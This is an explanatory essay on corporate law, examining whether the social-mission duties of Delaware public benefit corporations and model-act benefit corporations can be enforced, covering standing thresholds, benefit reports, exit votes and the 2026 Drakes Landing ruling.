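# Whether the mission duties of benefit corporations can be enforced: the legal debate

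## What the mission duty adds to ordinary corporate law

A benefit corporation is a for-profit company formed under a state statute that requires its directors to consider social and environmental effects as well as profit. Maryland passed the first such statute in 2010. That year B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies companies for their social and environmental record, introduced the Model Benefit Corporation Legislation (the model act), and many states have based their statutes on it. Delaware, the leading state for American corporate law, wrote its own statute in 2013, which calls these companies public benefit corporations (PBCs). The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic are both PBCs.

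Forty-two states and the District of Columbia now offer the form, according to the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026*, an annual survey from New York University's law school. The number of companies using it is much less certain. The center could confirm close to 7,000 from public records in 13 jurisdictions. More than 3,000 of those were in Colorado, where only about 1,000 were in good standing. Delaware publishes no list, though the center expects it to be among the states with the most benefit corporations. B Lab's private "B Corp" certification is separate from the legal form and open to companies of any legal form. Ben & Jerry's, for example, is certified but is not a benefit corporation, as Chang (2024) notes in *Substance over Symbolism*.

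Legal scholars disagree about whether anyone can make the directors of a benefit corporation honor its mission. Much of the disagreement is about what directors of ordinary companies owe to shareholders and whether courts enforce those duties.

### What directors owe, and how courts check

Directors are fiduciaries, people who must use the property they control for someone else's benefit. American courts began to treat them this way in the early nineteenth century. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) recounts an 1832 New York case in which directors obtained a charter to mine coal and then used the shareholders' money to speculate in stocks. The judge held that directors who willfully misapply a company's funds must compensate for the loss. Modern law divides the obligation into a duty of care, which requires directors to inform themselves and pay attention, and a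 duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders rather than for themselves.

When directors breach these duties, the harm usually falls on the company, so the claim belongs to the company. But the board decides whether the company sues, and it will seldom sue its own members. A shareholder can therefore bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, with any damages going to the company. A shareholder in an ordinary company needs no minimum holding, as David Yosifon explains in *Director Primacy to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation* (2025), but must have owned stock at the time of the alleged misconduct. Shareholders have this right because they are the residual claimants, who take whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else. If the company becomes insolvent, its creditors may also sue on its behalf, since they now have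 a claim to part of what remains. Being an employee, customer or neighbor of the company does not give someone this right.

Whether a suit succeeds depends on the difference between the standard of conduct and the standard of review, which is central to Laster's analysis. The standard of conduct is what directors ought to do. The standard of review is the test a court applies to decide whether they did it, and it is usually far more lenient. For most decisions, that test is the business judgment rule, under which the court will not ask whether the directors chose well if they informed themselves, had no personal stake and acted in good faith.

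*Kahn v. Sullivan* (1991) illustrates how much discretion this leaves directors. The board of Occidental Petroleum decided to build a $50 million museum for the personal art collection of its chief executive, Armand Hammer, and pledged another $35 million to run it. Shareholders objected, but the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed a ruling that the business judgment rule protected the decision, without requiring proof that the museum would earn the company anything beyond good will.

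Courts review some decisions more closely. They apply enhanced scrutiny to takeover defenses and sales of control, asking whether the directors acted reasonably. When directors have a conflict of interest, they may have to prove that the deal was entirely fair.

### Whose interests the duty serves

*McRitchie* contains an unusually full account of what the standard of conduct requires in an ordinary Delaware company. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that most shareholders hold diversified portfolios. When Meta raises its profits by damaging teenagers' health or political life, he said, it harms the wider economy and therefore its own shareholders. He wanted directors to owe their duties to shareholders as diversified investors.

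Laster dismissed the case. He held that directors must seek to maximize the long-term value of the particular company they serve, for the benefit of its shareholders as residual claimants. Directors may consider workers, customers or the public, and often should, but only "instrumentally", as a means to that value. They may not pursue that value by knowingly breaking the law.

Laster relied heavily on *Revlon* (1986). The board of Revlon, a cosmetics company up for sale, favored one bidder partly because that bidder promised to support the value of notes the company had issued. The Delaware Supreme Court found that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty. Keeping lenders happy can help shareholders while a company carries on, but it could no longer do so once the board had decided to sell for cash. *McRitchie* is a trial-court ruling on a dispute between two ideas of the shareholder's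 interest, so its authority on workers and communities comes mostly from older Supreme Court decisions like *Revlon*.

### The three interests in section 365(a)

The balancing requirement gives a PBC's directors a different standard of conduct. Under section 365(a), in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the board must balance the stockholders' financial interests against what is best for the people whom the company's conduct "materially affected" and against the particular public benefit that its charter names. That benefit can be any positive effect on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders as such.

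Suppose a PBC makes hearing aids, and its charter names better hearing for people on low incomes as its public benefit. Moving assembly to a cheaper plant would save $4 million a year and put 200 people out of work. Shareholders would gain financially, but the workers and their town would be materially affected. The move might also advance the named benefit if the company passed the savings on in lower prices. An ordinary board could keep the old plant only if it believed that doing so would pay in the long run, perhaps through loyal staff and fewer defects. The PBC's board could keep it even if it believed that shareholders would end up poorer. It could also approve the move, but it would have to weigh the workers, the town and the named benefit along with the shareholders' return.

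The section does not specify how much weight each interest should get. Yosifon reads "balance" as an instruction to consider and rank the interests, which is more an ethical judgment than a calculation. He points out that the interests will often conflict, since higher wages, for example, can mean higher prices. On his account, an ordinary board must pursue profit but has wide discretion over how, while a PBC's board also has discretion over the goal.

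The model act has the same general design with different wording. Directors "shall consider" the effects of their actions on shareholders, employees, customers, communities and the environment. Every company must also pursue a "general public benefit", meaning a material positive impact on society and the environment taken as a whole, whereas Delaware requires only the specific benefit named in the charter.

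In *The Corrosion Critique of Benefit Corporations* (2021), Brett McDonnell divides corporate law into three categories. Under shareholder-only law, other groups matter only as a means to shareholder value. Under stakeholder-optional law, directors may give other groups weight of their own, and under stakeholder-mandatory law they must. He puts Delaware's ordinary companies in the first category and benefit corporations, in Delaware and elsewhere, in the third.

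### The argument that the form is unnecessary

B Lab promoted the benefit corporation largely as a way to free directors who wanted to do good from what it said was a legal duty to put profit first. Lynn Stout, a corporate-law scholar, denied in *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012) that the law imposes any such duty. Joo (2025) applies the same reasoning to benefit corporations in *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, arguing that the statutes are redundant because they release directors from a duty that no court will enforce.

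Joo writes that a complaint that directors failed to enrich shareholders does not state a claim. A court also could not apply a rule requiring directors to maximize profit. A company can always make slightly more, by cutting wages by a fraction of a cent or buying cheaper paper towels for the restrooms, so no board could ever show that it had done all it could.

The other side usually cites two cases. In *Dodge v. Ford* (Michigan, 1919), the court declared that a business corporation exists primarily for its shareholders' profit. But as Joo points out, it let Ford keep spending on expansion and ordered a dividend only because the company had withheld one in bad faith. In *eBay v. Newmark* (Delaware, 2010), the founders of Craigslist, a mostly free classified-ads site, adopted a plan to restrict eBay's ability to buy or sell shares in the company. The court struck the plan down, but it was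 applying enhanced scrutiny, and the founders had said openly that they did not care to make more money. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, reads *eBay* as holding that directors may not make any interest other than the shareholders' an end in itself. Joo replies that Strine's own wording covers only a director who admits to doing so, which would make the duty very small.

Chang also relies on constituency statutes, which in many states let the directors of ordinary companies consider employees, customers, communities and others. McDonnell counts 33 of these statutes, most of which came out of the takeover fights of the 1980s. Minnesota's, which he takes as typical, provides that a director "may" consider these groups. Delaware, the state that matters most, has no such statute, so this part of Chang's argument does not apply there. Permission to consider other groups may also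 have little effect. Joo cites an empirical study that found that companies in states with constituency statutes gave less attention to shareholders but no more to anyone else.

Joo is persuasive about everyday business decisions. Given the Occidental museum case, it is hard to imagine a charitable project that a careful board could not defend. He is less persuasive about sales of control, because the Revlon directors lost in court for looking after someone other than the shareholders. Chang answers that courts seldom award damages in such cases and that the *Revlon* requirements no longer apply once a majority of shareholders has approved the sale, but these points only narrow the profit duty.

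In *A Strong First Step* (2025), Michael Dorff replies to Joo that shareholder primacy, the rule that directors must put shareholders' returns first, is the law of Delaware. Most corporate scholars and practitioners agree, and Yosifon calls it "black letter corporate law". Dorff concedes that the rule is very hard to enforce. But companies' lawyers cite it when they advise directors, and he thinks boards often act as though a court would enforce it. Joo attributes the pursuit of profit to incentives, above all executive pay tied to the share price. Dorff answers that boards design pay that way because they are trying to do what they understand the law to require. Outsiders can't easily test this because legal advice to boards is confidential. It does fit the way lawyers work, since few would tell a client to ignore a rule just because nobody is likely to sue.

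Dorff and Joo disagree less than they appear to, because Dorff is describing the standard of conduct and Joo the standard of review. *McRitchie* supports Dorff on the first and leaves Joo's point about the second largely intact. Even if every ordinary board is free to favor its workers or the environment, as the redundancy argument holds, only a benefit corporation's board has to consider them for their own sake. Joo replies that the model act requires directors only to consider other groups, never to act in favor of any of them.

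### The worry about ordinary companies

Some critics think the benefit corporation form does harm because, if the law provides a special kind of company for directors who care about more than profit, people may conclude that all other directors are forbidden to. Mark Underberg, a retired corporate lawyer, raised the objection in a 2012 blog post, warning of a false dichotomy between "good" and "bad" companies, and several law professors developed it. Chang and Joo both repeat it. The drafters anticipated this objection. The model act includes a clause denying any implication for ordinary companies, and section 368 of the Delaware Code provides that the PBC rules do not affect the law for other corporations. The critics doubt that such clauses do much to change what managers and judges believe.

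McDonnell, who named this the corrosion critique, thinks it is right in some states and wrong in others. Where a constituency statute exists, directors may already give other groups independent weight, so it is misleading to tell them they need a new corporate form to do so. By his count, 27 states have both a constituency statute and a benefit corporation statute. He rejects the critique in Delaware because directors of ordinary corporations there may not give other groups independent weight. *McRitchie*, decided three years later, supports him. Most of the decisions Laster relied on for the shareholder-only rule, including *Revlon*, predate the PBC statute by decades, so the statute can hardly have produced the rule.

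Yosifon has raised a subtler version of the worry. He argued that an ordinary Delaware company could always opt out of shareholder primacy by writing a different goal into its charter, and that courts might now infer that becoming a PBC is the only way. Laster's opinion offers some reassurance, because he drafted sample charter clauses that would direct an ordinary company's board to serve diversified investors. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) welcomed this part of the ruling as a bonus. However, the clauses concern investors rather than a social mission, and no court has had to enforce one.

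McDonnell advises supporters of the form to stop presenting it as a release. He thinks the better case is that it lets a company commit to a mission in a way that investors, customers and employees can believe, though he is not sure it succeeds. Such a commitment depends on the duty having some force. Dorff, who defends the form on other grounds, accepts that the same deference protects an ordinary board that cares too much about things other than profit and a benefit corporation's board that cares too little about them. Delaware's statute adds further protections for directors, including a limit on which shareholders may sue. The first Delaware decision on the balancing requirement, in the Drakes Landing case, came only in July 2026.

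Equal deference need not produce equal results, either. Share prices and executive pay push directors toward profit whether or not anyone sues, and nothing comparable pushes them toward the mission. If the hearing-aid company moves its plant, its board can say that it weighed the loss of 200 jobs against cheaper devices and chose the cheaper devices. Courts let Occidental build a museum for its chairman, so they have little reason to question that explanation.

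## Who can enforce the duty under the Delaware and model statutes

A court will consider the hearing-aid board's explanation only if someone with the right to sue challenges the decision. Under both Delaware's statute and the model act, that person will nearly always be a shareholder. The 200 workers who lose their jobs and the patients who were supposed to get cheaper devices have no claim under either.

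Bill Clark, a lawyer at Drinker Biddle, drafted the model act (Murray 2014, *Social Enterprise Innovation*). Delaware's statute came from the bar committee that proposes changes to the state's corporate law. Frederick Alexander, who chaired the committee at the time, recalls in *The Public Benefit Corporation Guidebook* (2016) that its first reaction to B Lab was "far from positive". Members thought regulation was a better answer to social harms, and they feared that managers would abuse wider discretion to fend off hostile takeovers. After the governor and the secretary of state encouraged them to reconsider, they wrote their own version. The American Bar Association's Model Business Corporation Act, a template for general corporation law, now has a benefit corporation chapter too.

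| | Delaware | Model act |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit | At least one specific benefit, named in the charter | A general public benefit; specific benefits are optional |
| Who may sue | Shareholders who meet the threshold | The company, larger shareholders and larger owners of a parent company; in many versions also any director and anyone the articles name |
| Shareholder threshold | 2% of all shares or, for a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less | 2% of a class or series of shares |
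| Benefit report | At least every two years, to shareholders, by standards the board chooses | Every year, to the public, by a third-party standard |
| Vote to leave the form | A majority of voting stock (two-thirds until 2020) | Two-thirds |

The difference in the first row affects how easily a plaintiff could prove a breach. Joo thinks a duty to create general public benefit is impossible to violate because almost anything would satisfy it. Alexander suggests that Delaware's drafters had a similar worry, and that directors will find it harder to ignore a benefit written into the charter. But he advises companies to word the benefit broadly so that they seldom have to amend it. For example, a company that feeds schoolchildren should name nutritious meals as its benefit without saying how it provides them.

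### Delaware's ownership threshold

Section 367 of the Delaware Code bars any action to enforce the balancing requirement unless the plaintiffs own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the plaintiffs need either 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. Shareholders may combine their holdings to reach the threshold. Plaintiffs must also meet the usual conditions for a derivative suit.

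While a PBC worth $100 billion is private, a shareholder or group must own 2% of its shares, worth $2 billion, to sue. The founders and largest investors may qualify, but they often sit on the board or choose who does, so they would be challenging decisions they helped shape. Once the company lists its shares, a shareholder or group needs only $2 million of stock, or 0.002% of the company. Two hundred people with $10,000 each could meet that threshold. The $2 million figure matters only for listed companies worth more than $100 million, because in smaller ones 2% of the shares is worth less.

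Alexander describes the threshold as a way to reserve these suits for shareholders with an appreciable stake. The threshold applies only to the balancing requirement, so someone with ten shares can still bring a derivative suit accusing a PBC's directors of enriching themselves, but cannot sue them for neglecting the mission.

Delaware tightened the section in 2020. The earlier text let shareholders above the threshold bring a derivative suit, but left it unclear whether anyone could avoid the threshold by bringing another type of action. Alexander raised the possibility of a double derivative suit, in which a parent company's shareholder sues on behalf of its subsidiary. A small shareholder in an ordinary parent company might have used one to enforce the mission of a PBC subsidiary without owning any of the subsidiary's stock. The current text covers "any individual, derivative or any other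 type of action" and requires the plaintiffs to own the PBC's shares themselves, so it seems to rule out such a suit.

Under section 365(b), a director owes no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the named public benefit, or any other interest that the company's conduct materially affects. The hearing-aid board must balance the workers' interests but owes them no duty to do so. Workers who own shares may count them toward the threshold like any other stockholder, but their employment does not help them meet it. Section 367 also appears to bar an insolvent company's creditors from suing to enforce the balancing requirement, unless they own enough of its stock.

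### The model act's longer list of plaintiffs

Under section 305 of the model act, claims about the mission can be brought only in a benefit enforcement proceeding, and section 305(c) lists who may start one. The company may sue directly. Since the board decides whether the company sues, that right will probably matter mainly when new directors want to sue their predecessors. Everyone else on the list must sue derivatively.

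Under the model act, shareholders qualify if they owned at least 2% of a class or series of shares when the alleged misconduct took place. Measuring by class can help a small investor. If a company has 99 million common shares and one million preferred shares, someone with 20,000 preferred shares qualifies while owning 0.02% of the total. However, the model act has no dollar alternative for listed companies, so it is much harder for shareholders of large ones to use than Delaware's statute, despite its reputation as the stricter of the two. In a listed company worth $100 billion with a single class of stock, plaintiffs would need to own $2 billion in shares, a thousand times what Delaware requires.

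People who own at least 5% of a parent company may also sue to enforce a subsidiary's mission duties. Without this rule, a benefit corporation owned entirely by another company might have no shareholder willing to sue, because the parent usually picks the subsidiary's directors.

Versions of the model statute differ on who else can sue. In the excerpt that Prince reproduces in *B Lab Statutory Model*, part of an online textbook, the list ends with the owners of a parent company. Joo, citing a 2014 draft, includes directors. The *Right of Action* section of the Maine Revised Statutes includes any director and any other person specified in the articles or bylaws. Under a provision like Maine's, a dissenting director can sue the rest of the board without owning a share, whereas in Delaware the same director would have to meet the ownership threshold.

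Under these statutes, the people a mission is meant to help can sue only if the company's articles give them that right. If the hearing-aid company were in Maine, its articles could give a patients' association or a union the right to sue. But the company decides whether to name anyone, and its shareholders could later amend the articles to take the right away. Delaware's section 367 has no provision for naming other plaintiffs.

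Some states have also changed the ownership thresholds for suing. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Benefit enforcement proceeding* section lets any shareholder sue, however small the holding. The Vermont Statutes' *Right of action* section also has no 2% rule, but it requires owners of a parent company to hold 10% of it. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes, a court that finds a violation "without justification" may order reimbursement of the plaintiff's reasonable expenses, including attorney's fees. This could matter a good deal, because a shareholder who sues over a mission pays for lawyers and stands to gain little personally.

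### Doubts about relying on shareholders

Soon after the first statutes passed, Dana Brakman Reiser argued in *Benefit Corporations* (2011) that shareholders would be poor enforcers. Shareholders make money when directors drift from the mission toward profit. Even a shareholder who cared about the mission would struggle to prove a breach, because the statutes contain no rule for choosing between profit and social good.

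She compared the benefit corporation with the nonprofit and the United Kingdom's community interest company. As with benefit corporations, the law lets very few private people sue a nonprofit's directors, partly so that people will agree to serve, but state attorneys general and the Internal Revenue Service supervise nonprofits. The community interest company, created in 2004 for businesses with a community purpose, has its own regulator, which can investigate companies and remove their directors. American benefit corporation statutes adopted the nonprofit's limits on private suits but did not assign a public official to supervise the companies.

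Joo uses the example of Patagonia, an outdoor clothing company and California benefit corporation. Its articles name a "Just, Equitable and Supportive Working Environment" among its public benefits. In June 2024 it gave 90 remote customer-service workers 72 hours to choose between moving to one of seven cities and leaving with severance pay. A spokesperson said the team was heavily overstaffed. The workers could not bring a benefit enforcement proceeding. The Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit, owns 98% of Patagonia's equity, all of it nonvoting, and a trust controlled by the founding family owns the voting shares and elects the board. Joo doubts that even a shareholder could win, because the articles are vague and do not mention wages or job security.

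The Patagonia example is more telling than Brakman Reiser's general argument because the company's owners do not seek personal profit. Even owners sincerely committed to a mission may have no reason to defend the particular people a decision hurts. The Holdfast Collective, for instance, spends its dividends on environmental causes, so money saved on customer service can go to another part of the mission.

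In *To B or not to B* (2017), Burba proposes giving shareholders and some outside stakeholders more power to enforce the duty than the model act does. This would give the right to sue to people with a reason to use it, but their interests conflict. Workers might sue the hearing-aid company if it moves its plant, and patients on low incomes might sue if it stays and keeps its prices high. A court would then be choosing between the groups, which is the job the statutes give to the board. Limiting the right to those who benefit under the charter would avoid some of this conflict when they are a small, identifiable group. It would not help with a company like Anthropic, whose stated purpose, as the Future of Life Institute records, is to develop AI for "the long-term benefit of humanity".

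### Whether an attorney general can step in

Hacker (2016), in *"Profit, People, Planet" Perverted*, proposes that state attorneys general enforce the duty, with oversight modeled partly on the British regulator. He worries about sham benefit corporations that charge socially conscious customers extra and deliver little in return. A public official would not need to own shares and could consider all the affected groups together, but might have other priorities and never bring a case.

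Hacker thinks attorneys general probably lack the power to enforce the duty currently, because benefit corporations are for-profit companies and receive no special tax advantages. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments from OpenAI, but their leverage came from their authority over the charity that controls it.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, reports that Nevada is an exception because its attorney general has independent standing to sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission. The claim appears in a comparison of AI companies that covers Elon Musk's xAI, which had registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada. The Institute cites news items and a press release from Nevada's secretary of state. But under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Actions or claims against benefit corporations, directors or officers*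 (2022), only the company may bring a benefit enforcement proceeding directly, and any other plaintiff must sue derivatively. An attorney general suing independently would be doing neither, so the Institute's claim looks mistaken.

### What benefit reports reveal

Shareholders who are considering suing directors or voting them out rely mainly on the benefit report to learn what the board has done for the mission. A Delaware PBC must give its shareholders this report at least every two years. It must cover the board's objectives for the named benefit and for the people the company affects, the standards the board has adopted to measure progress, facts about the results, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board therefore chooses the standards and also assesses the company's performance. Delaware does not require the company to publish the report.

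The model act requires an annual public report that assesses the company against a third-party standard. But Joo points out that nobody has to audit the report, and that the act specifies no penalty for filing a false one or none at all. A few states had stronger rules when Brakman Reiser surveyed the statutes in 2011. In New Jersey, a company that failed to file could lose its benefit corporation status. Vermont required companies to submit the report to a shareholder vote, though its statute did not specify what would follow a rejection. New Jersey, Vermont and Hawaii also required the report to include a "benefit director's" opinion on whether the company had kept to its purposes.

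The third-party standard is a weaker check than it sounds. Brakman Reiser found that the early statutes required standard-setters to be independent and open about their criteria but set no minimum for how strict those criteria must be. According to Joo, B Lab's certification meets the model act's requirements. A company needs 80 out of 200 points to earn it, with no minimum in any category, so a good record on governance can make up for a poor one on pollution.

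Joo contrasts B Lab's treatment of two companies. It certified Nespresso, Nestlé's coffee business, in 2022, although Nespresso answered "None of the Above" when asked which aspects of its supply chain's labor and environmental record it had verified. The next year B Lab refused to recertify Chris King Precision Components, a small bicycle-parts maker known for low-waste machining, and the company gave up because of the time and expense. Joo picked these cases to make his point, so they don't show how often the scores mislead. They do support Delaware's decision to let each company choose its own standard, especially for small companies that would struggle with the paperwork.

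That flexibility lets a Delaware company share its reports only with its shareholders, unless its charter or bylaws require it to publish them. Those documents may also require it to report every year or use an outside standard. Because the state publishes no list of PBCs, outsiders have no practical way to find out how many companies produce the reports. The hearing-aid company's workers could not sue over the plant, and they might never learn how the board had measured its effect on them.

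### Leaving the form

Brakman Reiser regarded the shareholder vote needed to give up benefit corporation status as one of the form's more useful protections. The early statutes generally required holders of at least two-thirds of the shares to approve a return to ordinary status. Anyone with slightly more than a third could therefore block the change and keep the mission in place without having to prove in court that directors had done anything wrong.

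Delaware once had the same rule, but it originally required ordinary companies that wanted to become PBCs to get approval from 90% of each class of stock. Legislators lowered that to two-thirds in August 2015 because, Alexander writes, they were concerned that hardly any existing company could reach 90%. Shareholders who had not voted for the conversion could also demand appraisal, in which the Court of Chancery sets a fair value for their shares and the company has to buy them at that price. Shareholders of companies with listed or widely held stock generally did not have this right.

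In 2020 Delaware repealed the two-thirds votes and this special appraisal right. Section 363, which contained them, now covers only mergers involving certain nonprofits. By default, a majority of the voting stock can make a company a benefit corporation or end that status. Existing companies can convert more easily because they no longer need a two-thirds vote or the cash to buy out objectors. But a founder with 40% of the votes, who could once have blocked an exit alone, now needs the support of other shareholders. If a shareholder sues over the mission, the majority can also vote to remove it from the charter, which ends the duty for future decisions.

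A Delaware company's charter may still require a two-thirds vote. If the company also commits to annual public reports and an outside standard, it comes close to the model act on everything except who may sue. Under Section 367, a charter cannot give the right to sue to a director who owns too little stock, or to the workers at the hearing-aid plant.

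## How courts review directors' balancing and what they can order

A shareholder who owns enough of a Delaware PBC to sue over its mission must then overcome the section 365(b) safe harbor. Under this rule, directors have satisfied their fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders if their balancing decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". For 13 years lawyers had to guess how a court would apply it. In 2025 Dorff reported a "complete absence" of judicial opinions on the governance of benefit corporations in any state, though some suits may have settled or ended without a reported opinion. Delaware's first such opinion came on July 29, 2026, when Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) dismissed a suit against three directors of a student-loan company in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*

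### The three parts of the safe harbor

A director is disinterested if she has no personal stake that conflicts with her duty. Under Section 365(c) of the Delaware Code, owning the PBC's stock does not by itself create a conflict, unless it would in an ordinary company. But stock gives a PBC director a reason to favor stockholders over the other two interests she is supposed to balance, whereas in an ordinary company it gives her the same interest as the people she serves. If the hearing-aid company's directors own a tenth of its shares, they still count as disinterested even though moving the plant makes them richer.

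The statute does not define "informed". Cook gave the word its ordinary meaning and looked to existing Delaware law, which requires directors to gather the material information reasonably available to them. How strictly a court checks this depends on the standard of review. Under the business judgment rule, a court faults directors only for gross negligence, which Delaware courts treat as close to recklessness. Under enhanced scrutiny, the court asks whether the directors' efforts to gather information fell outside a range of reasonableness. Cook did not decide which test applies when a PBC's board sells control.

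He read the last part of the safe harbor as a ban on waste. Waste occurs only when a company gives something up for essentially nothing, so a board can make a very poor bargain without committing it.

Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, say section 365(b) works as "a statutory business judgment rule", citing Strine, who made the same point in 2014. Section 365(b) does not mention good faith, which the ordinary rule requires, but Strine assumed that the section protected only good-faith balancing.

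### The MPower rescue

MPower Financing, a Delaware PBC, lends to international students at American colleges and universities. Its agreements with its own lenders required it to have at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, and it had failed to raise the money from investors. Two funds, Tilden Park and King Street, already held nearly $109 million of its debt and 25.5% of its common stock. Tilden Park had chosen two of MPower's directors.

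On January 20 the funds offered $15 million. On January 30, a day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million and added a right to convert their existing debt into stock at $2.04 a share, a price later increased to $2.25. MPower's last funding round, in 2021, had valued the stock at $15.50 a share. Conversion would give the funds nearly 85% of the company and reduce everyone else's combined stake from 74.5% to 15%.

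The board provisionally approved the terms, with Tilden Park's two directors abstaining, and appointed a committee of three disinterested directors to consider the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, who looked for a less dilutive alternative. The adviser turned away a group of existing shareholders who offered to raise $20 million. The company's lawyer and chief executive favored a shareholder vote, and owners of more than half the stock wrote to the board to object to the deal and ask for a vote. The committee approved the financing on March 28 without a shareholder vote. The funds agreed to lend about $28 million and gained the right to appoint seven directors.

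Shareholders with nearly 30% of the common stock, far above the 2% threshold, sued the committee members for breach of fiduciary duty and the funds for aiding the breach. They said the adviser had not searched thoroughly or approached obvious investors such as Sallie Mae. They objected to the dilution of their shares and did not allege that MPower had neglected its students or that the new owners would. The first Delaware ruling on the balancing requirement therefore came in a suit by investors who wanted a better deal for themselves, and the directors used the requirement as a defense.

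### No duty to get the best price

Neither side seemed to dispute that the financing was a sale of control. In an ordinary company, *Revlon* would have required the board to seek the best price reasonably available. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because a board that must balance three interests cannot pursue only one of them.

This part of the ruling deals with a problem that helped start the benefit corporation movement. In 1999 Unilever offered to buy Ben & Jerry's. The founders feared for the company's social mission and organized a rival bid but could not match Unilever's price. Shareholders sued, and Unilever bought the company in 2000. In *Strange Creatures*, a student note in the *Columbia Business Law Review*, Lacovara (2011) uses the sale to ask what a benefit corporation's directors should do in the same position. After *Drakes Landing*, a Delaware PBC's board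 can accept a lower bid from a buyer it trusts with the mission, but the decision does not require it to.

Cook left open whether courts should still apply enhanced scrutiny when the board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) sells control. Such a sale can tempt directors to favor their own interests, whether or not the company has a mission. He suggested that under "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, courts might ask whether the directors' balancing was within a range of reasonableness.

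Using enhanced scrutiny to examine how much weight directors gave the mission is hard to reconcile with section 365(b). If directors satisfy their duties by being informed and disinterested and avoiding waste, enhanced scrutiny may do no more than raise the standard for being informed. Cook also cites a 2014 article by Alexander and others, who thought courts might review whether the board had obtained enough total value but defer to it on how to divide that value between shareholders and public beneficiaries. Under that approach, stricter review would do little for someone who thought the mission had received too small a share.

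### Why the complaint failed

The plaintiffs conceded that the committee was disinterested and that they had no facts showing gross negligence. Their remaining argument was that the committee had not reasonably informed itself. Cook replied that PBC directors have to inform themselves about three interests, and the complaint addressed only one, the shareholders' financial interest. The plaintiffs also did not allege waste, and could not plausibly have done so, because MPower received cash it badly needed.

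In a later brief, the plaintiffs argued that the committee had done no balancing, since nothing in the record showed any. Cook rejected this argument because plaintiffs cannot add to a complaint through a brief, and because the plaintiffs were asking the directors to prove that they had balanced. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders inspect some company records before they sue. The plaintiffs had not tried to do this, so Cook gave little weight to their objection that they lacked evidence.

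The claim against the two funds also failed. Section 365(b) treats the directors as having committed no breach, so it also protects outsiders accused of helping them breach their duties. A Delaware charter provision that spares directors from damages does not give outsiders that protection. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) advises companies to consider this broader protection when they structure deals. It would also protect a buyer that presses a PBC's board to abandon the mission.

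Cook dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot refile it. Sidley's analysis, published in September, mentions no appeal. The Delaware Supreme Court could still read the safe harbor differently in another case.

### Damages and injunctions

Even a successful mission suit is unlikely to produce damages. The model act, as reproduced by Prince, provides that a benefit corporation is not liable for monetary damages for failing to pursue or create a public benefit. Massachusetts and California have enacted the same bar, California in section 14623 of its Corporations Code. The bar covers only the company, but Dorff writes that the statutes largely insulate directors from personal liability too. California also lets any shareholder sue, as Massachusetts does, and has a reimbursement rule like Nevada's.

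An exculpation provision in a Delaware corporation's charter frees directors from paying damages for some breaches of duty. MPower had one, and *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) describes such provisions as customary. They cover carelessness but not disloyalty or bad faith, so a plaintiff who wants damages has to prove that the directors were disloyal or acted in bad faith.

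Cook wrote that a plaintiff could conceivably show bad faith by alleging that directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance the three interests. He took the phrase from a Delaware Supreme Court decision about directors selling an ordinary company. Under section 365(c), however, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty when a court applies an exculpation provision or the law on reimbursing directors' legal costs, unless the directors have a conflict of interest. Exculpation would therefore spare disinterested directors from damages even if they never thought about the mission. The directors in *Drakes Landing* had not relied on section 365(c), so Cook did not rule on it. He also left unclear whether a director's conflict would matter if that director took no part in the decision.

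A company can change this, because section 365(c) applies "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides". Founders who want directors to face real liability could state in the certificate that a failure to balance is a breach of loyalty, or leave out the exculpation clause. They might then find it harder to recruit directors.

Exculpation does not stop a court from issuing an injunction, an order to do or not do something. But when a director or officer has a conflict of interest in a deal, section 144 can block both injunctions and damages if disinterested directors approved the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. Cook said he would almost certainly have dismissed the case against MPower's committee on this ground too.

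An injunction is most useful before a deal closes. The MPower plaintiffs sued more than four months after the committee's approval. The court refused to expedite the case, and the plaintiffs dropped their request for an injunction at the April 2026 hearing.

### A suit over the hearing-aid plant

Suppose the hearing-aid company is a private Delaware PBC, and its board moves the plant after looking at a single page of projected savings. A shareholder who owns 3% of the stock and cares about the mission wants to sue.

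If a shareholder's holding is large enough to sue and her claim is derivative, she must first ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. Delaware courts usually excuse the request only when at least half the directors have a conflict of interest, lack independence from someone who does, or face a substantial likelihood of liability. Directors seldom face that likelihood if the charter exculpates them.

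She also needs evidence of what the board considered, so she should ask for its minutes under section 220. A 2025 law narrowed access to some corporate records, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld it in February 2026, as Montgomery (2026) reports in *Del. Supreme Court OKs Disputed Corporate Law Rework*. Even if she gets the minutes, they may not help her, because Greco and Guarnera advise PBC boards to record their consideration of each interest in minutes and board papers. Wachtell Lipton (2026), another corporate law firm, warns that the PBC form "is not a free pass" and also recommends a clear record. If the hearing-aid board followed this advice, a paragraph about the 200 workers would probably defeat her claim.

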